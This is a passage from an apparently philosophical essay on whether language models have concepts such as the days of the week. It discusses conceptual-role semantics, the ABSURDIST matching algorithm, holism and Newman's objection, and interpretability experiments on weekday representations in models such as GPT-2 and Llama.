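| Pattern of use in text | How often the word occurs near "Monday", "morning" or "election" | Co-occurrence counts, static word embeddings |
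| Part in inference | Together with "two days after", it leads to "Thursday" | Questions to the model, patching, steering |

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, trace the focus on patterns of use in text to the linguist Zellig Harris, who suggested in the 1950s that the contexts in which a word occurs reveal its meaning. They also note that this approach can lose the meaning carried by word order. For example, averaging the word vectors for "a law book" gives the same result as averaging them for "a book law", although the phrases mean different things.

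Similarity leaves out even more of inference. Tuesday and Wednesday are neighbours on the circle, so their activations are close together, but if today is Tuesday, it cannot be Wednesday. Two names for the same day would also have activations close together, but each would imply the other. Distances therefore don't show whether one statement implies another or rules it out. They also can't capture the direction of an inference, because distance is symmetric and "it is Tuesday" implies "it is not the weekend" but not the reverse.

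Contrast-consistent search comes closest to using inference as a clue, because it relies on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But the rule constrains the researcher's probe, so finding a probe that satisfies it doesn't show whether the model itself ever infers from a statement that its negation is false.

The three kinds of role are connected. Patterns in text can produce the geometry, and a model can use the geometry in its inferences. So finding one kind of role is often a reason to expect another, but a researcher still has to test for it.

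### Can relations pick out a concept?

*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) begins with two opposing intuitions. The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum claimed that if every item in a huge database of common knowledge were renamed G001, G002 and so on, a reader could still work out from the connections what each one must be. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand.

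Goldstone and Rogosky tested a limited version of the first claim. Suppose that Joan and John each have a set of concepts, and the only available information is how similar each person's concepts are to one another. Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, tries to find which of Joan's concepts corresponds to which of John's. It keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each possible match and adjusts all of them repeatedly. For two sets of *n* concepts, the support for matching Joan's concept *q* with John's concept *x* is

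$$R(q,x)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r\neq q}\,\sum_{y\neq x} e^{-|D_{qr}-D'_{xy}|}\;C(r,y)$$

Here *D* and *D*′ are the two tables of distances, and *C*(*r*, *y*) is the current strength of the match between *r* and *y*. The formula gives strong support if *q* is as far from *r* as *x* is from *y*, and if *r* and *y* already seem to belong together. The algorithm raises or lowers each match according to

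$$N=\alpha E+\beta R-\chi I$$

The term *I* measures the strength of rival matches and keeps one concept from pairing with several others. *E* is any outside evidence for the match, such as a shared label. Setting *α* to zero leaves only the relations inside each system as evidence for the match.

For the simulations, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a square to represent Joan's concepts. They copied the points and shifted each copy slightly to represent John's. With typical shifts of 0.3% of the square's side, the algorithm matched all the points correctly less than half the time with three points, 74% of the time with five and 92% with 15. Larger systems were easier to match because each point had more relations to distinguish it. With shifts of 0.6%, the algorithm succeeded 23% of the time with three points and 17% with 15. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time with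 three points and less than once in a trillion tries with 15.

The algorithm could also distinguish two points with the same set of distances to the other points, because it used the relations among those other points as well. It usually got either every match right or none.

These results are good evidence that relations can be enough to match concepts, but the conditions were favourable. Randomly scattered points have irregular distances, unlike an ideal week, whose symmetries would leave the algorithm with several equally good answers. The noise was also tiny, at 0.6%, or six units in a thousand, and two people's concepts surely differ by more than that. The sensitivity to noise may come partly from the formula, which, as written, cuts a pair's support to less than 1% of its maximum for a mismatch of five units.

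With 15 items and shifts of 0.6%, the algorithm found 31% of the individual matches by relations alone. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave it outside information that favored one correct match from the start. If this had helped only that match, the figure could have risen to at most 35.6%. It rose much more, because each secure match helped to settle others.

Another simulation used ten items, with each point's position on the square as the outside evidence. Relations alone did better than positions alone, and an equal mixture of the two did better than either. Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that connections among concepts and connections to the world strengthen each other, so philosophers need not choose between them.

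A historical case shows the same effect with days of the week. When the survivors of Magellan's expedition reached the Cape Verde islands in 1522, it was Wednesday by their own count, but people on shore told them it was Thursday. The sailors had the relations among the days right, and every name was one day off. They could not have found the error from those relations alone, but being told the correct name of one day was enough to correct all seven.

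Goldstone and Rogosky say their algorithm could show that Joan's concept of a mushroom corresponds to John's, but not that either concept is about mushrooms.

### The case for language models

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that connections to the world matter less than critics of language models assume. They respond to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people. The octopus might learn to use "coconut" correctly in conversation but could not pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn meanings.

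Piantadosi and Hill reply that many words, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", have a meaning without referring to an object. Even a postage stamp could be made of glass or be too small to see, because its connection with payment, letters and delivery makes it a stamp. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not for others. Text can reveal these roles because people's concepts produced it, just as the moon's movements can reveal gravity.

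Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers cannot determine which meanings a model has from its training data or architecture, and must instead examine how its internal states relate to one another. This gives the study of relational geometry a philosophical purpose, but it leaves open which relations matter for meaning. Some of the evidence they cite is about similarity, such as the match between language models and human judgements of which words are alike.

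Another of their examples requires more than similarity. A symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way, so that "true and false" gives "false". The distances between four vectors for "and", "or", "true" and "false" don't determine how the symbols combine.

Combinations can have symmetries too. Swapping "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" at the same time leaves every line in the truth tables for "and" and "or" correct. The way the four symbols combine is therefore not enough to distinguish "and" from "or". That requires something else, such as a tendency to assert the statements marked "true".

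Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, provide the kind of evidence Piantadosi and Hill call for. They showed Llama 3 70B examples of descriptions paired with words, then gave it another description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. The model gave exactly the expected word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

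The other concepts in the prompt affected the model's answers. When the only example paired the test description with a false label, such as a random string, the model copied the label. With more correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. A system that only looked up the description in the prompt would have kept copying the false label.

Xu and colleagues then used RSA to compare the model's geometry under different sets of examples. The correlation with the geometry after 120 examples was 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24, so the relations among concepts became largely independent of the particular examples. The geometry also agreed with people's similarity ratings (0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText word vectors). In a task where people chose the odd one out of three objects, it predicted 52% of the choices. The best possible score was about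 68%, because people differ in their choices. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

Among many other models, those whose geometry was closer to that of Llama 3 70B tended to do better on tests of understanding and reasoning (correlation 0.83). Xu and colleagues think this supports the claim that predicting text can lead a model to the right conceptual roles.

The results show that prediction alone can produce a stable structure that resembles the human one. They are weaker evidence about roles in reasoning. Larger models tend to perform better on most tasks and to resemble another large model more closely, so the correlation between the two may not come from the geometry. Xu and colleagues changed the examples but did not intervene on the geometry. They acknowledge that models may not draw on these representations when generating ordinary text. If models don't,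 the representations would have the right positions without playing the corresponding roles in reasoning.

### Do two systems ever share a concept?

If all of a concept's relations determine its meaning, one difference can change the meaning of every connected concept. If John believes that mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows that they grow from spores, their concepts of mushrooms differ, and so do their concepts of everything connected with mushrooms. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that on this view two people may never share a concept. One person might not keep the same concept from one year to the next. Some philosophers accept the premise that all the relations matter. *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* (Rapaport, 2002) takes an expression's meaning to be its role in the complete system of expressions.

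Fodor considered it circular to reply that two people's concepts need only be similar. Suppose their concepts of George Washington are similar because they share most of their beliefs about him. The shared beliefs must then have the same content for both people, and sameness of content is what the theory was supposed to explain. If the beliefs are only similar, the theory still has to explain what makes them similar.

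The philosopher Paul Churchland answered in 1998 with a measure from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who had compared neural networks much as RSA does. They found that networks trained on the same task had similar geometries, even when their inputs were coded differently and they had different numbers of internal units. The comparison doesn't require the networks to share any feature or belief, because each distance is measured within a single network. Whole systems can therefore be more or less similar without the circularity that Fodor described.

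However, Laakso and Cottrell knew which activations to compare because they had given both networks the same items. Fodor could object that relying on these shared labels still presupposes sameness. ABSURDIST avoids the problem by finding the matches itself. It also sets a stricter standard than similarity. Joan's concept of a crocodile may be similar to John's concept of an alligator, but the two do not correspond if John's concept of a crocodile is a better match for Joan's.

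Lewis's method offers another solution, because he includes only platitudes that are common knowledge and accepts a near fit to them. What John did last Tuesday is then irrelevant to his concept of Tuesday. But it is hard to say in general which relations belong to a concept and which are just further beliefs, and Fodor and Lepore doubted that anyone could. The distinction is fairly easy to make for weekdays, where the order and a few facts about the weekend cover most of the role, but much harder for mushrooms.

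These replies make it reasonable to say that two systems have corresponding concepts, but they do not show that those concepts have the same content. The days of the week form a cycle of seven, and so do musical notes, which are named from A to G and then start again at A. If a model's seven activations matched the week perfectly, they would match the notes perfectly too.

### Seven cups in a week

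Newman's objection goes further, because it applies even to items with no interesting relations. Bertrand Russell had claimed that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied in 1928 that any collection with enough things in it has any structure you like.

Any seven things stand in some relation with the structure of a week. For example, we can number seven cups in any order and define a relation *R* that holds between one cup and another when the second cup's number comes next, with 1 following 7. We can do the same with seven activations, so saying that they stand in some such relation is trivial. In Lewis's terms, if a variable replaces "the day after" as well as the names of the days, the Ramsey sentence is true whenever there are seven things.

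Lewis replies to a similar argument by the philosopher John Winnie, who had a proof that more than one set of things always fits a scientific theory. The proof lets some O-terms change their meaning when they apply to the new things. Lewis insists that O-terms keep their ordinary meaning. If "the day after" keeps its ordinary meaning, seven cups do not form a week, because no cup is the day after another.

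Researchers can follow the same rule by choosing a relation before they look at the data. Euclidean distance between whole activations is one such relation. Fitting a projection brings back much of the freedom to adjust the relation to the data. But even a relation chosen in advance may make no difference to what the model does. For example, two activations could be far apart only in directions that later layers don't use.

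The better answer to Newman is to count only relations that the system itself uses. Claude 3.5 Haiku's comparison of character count with line width is a clear example, because researchers found it in the model's own computation. By contrast, the arc between Wednesday and Thursday in Llama has a definite length, but moving the activation halfway along it had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

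If only the relations a model uses count, geometry alone is not enough to find its concepts. The researcher also has to establish which relations the model uses, and a table of distances does not contain that information.

### Position without inference

Calendar arithmetic tests whether a concept's position in a structure is the same as its inferential role. GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, but it fails at this arithmetic. If a day's place on the circle were its whole role, the model would be able to use that place to work out that two days after Monday is Wednesday.

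GPT-2 may still use the circle, for example to help predict that "Wednesday" follows "Monday, Tuesday," in a list, which would be a small part of the conceptual role. A child who can recite the days but cannot say what comes three days after Friday also has part of the concept. So the failure at arithmetic shows that a day can have a good position in the structure without much of the conceptual role, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has no concept of Tuesday.

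In Llama 3.1 8B, place in a structure and conceptual role are separate in another way. The circle may help the model identify the day in the question, but the model does the addition with ordinary numbers, even though addition is the step most like moving around a calendar.

The result shows that the circle is not the same thing as the role, since a different mechanism can carry out the inference that the role requires. This is not evidence against the model having the concept. For Lewis, a role doesn't specify what occupies it, and he allows that different neural states could play the same role in different organisms. People also work out dates in different ways, some with their fingers and some by picturing a calendar.

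Correct answers do not settle the matter either. Millière and Buckner discuss Block's 1981 thought experiment about a machine that passes for an intelligent person because its programmers have stored a good reply to everything anyone might say. Most philosophers deny that such a machine would be intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

A small version of this machine could store the answers to all 49 weekday questions. It would answer "two days after Tuesday" and "five days after Tuesday" from separate entries, with no shared state for Tuesday. But when Engels and colleagues changed a day's place on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the answers tended to change in the right way across questions with different numbers of days. One state therefore contributes to many inferences, as the role of a concept requires.

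### What would count as finding the role?

A relational search could test for a conceptual role by using the model's answers as the relation. Suppose a researcher has found seven unnamed clusters of activations that form a circle. They insert the average activation of one cluster at the blank in the prompt "The day after ___ is", and the model answers. They then put the answer into an ordinary sentence and check which of the seven clusters its activation falls into. Repeating this for each cluster gives a function *F* from clusters to clusters, and the researcher never has to match a cluster to a day.

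If the clusters have the successor role of weekdays, applying *F* repeatedly must pass through all seven before returning to the first. Only 720 of the 823,543 functions from a set of seven items to itself do this, or about 1 in 1,144. The test includes wrap-around, because a list that stopped on Sunday would not form a closed loop.

Other questions then have no freedom left. Write *Fₖ* for the function that results from asking what comes *k* days later, with negative *k* for earlier days. The answers must satisfy

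$$F_k=F^k \quad\text{and}\quad F_{-1}=F^{-1}$$

Moving two days forward must give the same result as moving one day forward twice, and moving one day back must undo moving one day forward. A model that had learned only the answers for one step could pass the first test and fail these.

The researcher supplies the relation by writing "the day after" in the prompt, and this phrase corresponds to the fixed O-term in Lewis's formula. This blocks Newman's objection, because the order comes from what the model does with the states, not from a relation the researcher invented to fit them. The seven rotations remain possible. The researcher could choose between them by asking on which days most offices close.

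A fuller test would also cover what leads to the state and what else it leads to:

- **Different routes in.** "Tuesday", "Tues." and "the day after Monday" should all produce a state that works in the same way.
- **Different uses.** Replacing the state should change whether the model expects an office to be open, as well as its answers to sums.
- **Exclusion.** If a meeting is on Tuesday and takes place only once, the model should reject the claim that it is on Wednesday.
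- **Limits.** The replacement should leave answers that do not depend on the day unchanged, or the researcher may simply have disrupted the model.

Existing experiments meet some of these conditions, but Engels and colleagues used labels to make their replacements and tested mainly arithmetic. Mistral and Llama also got many weekday questions wrong without any intervention. On Lewis's account, the models could still come close enough to filling the role to have the concept, but he gives no exact threshold for how close is enough.

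Llama adds months reliably until the sum goes past December, and much less reliably afterwards. It therefore fits the successor part of the role better than the wrap-around part, which distinguishes a cycle from a list. Reporting results separately for each part would show which ones a model satisfies, while an average over all questions would hide this difference.

A model could pass all these tests and still have no way to determine what day it is. In Harman's version of the theory, the role of the concept "Tuesday" includes its connection to actual Tuesdays, so a model would also need a source for the current date, such as a clock or its prompt. Piantadosi and Hill would say that this connection enriches a concept that already has some meaning without it.
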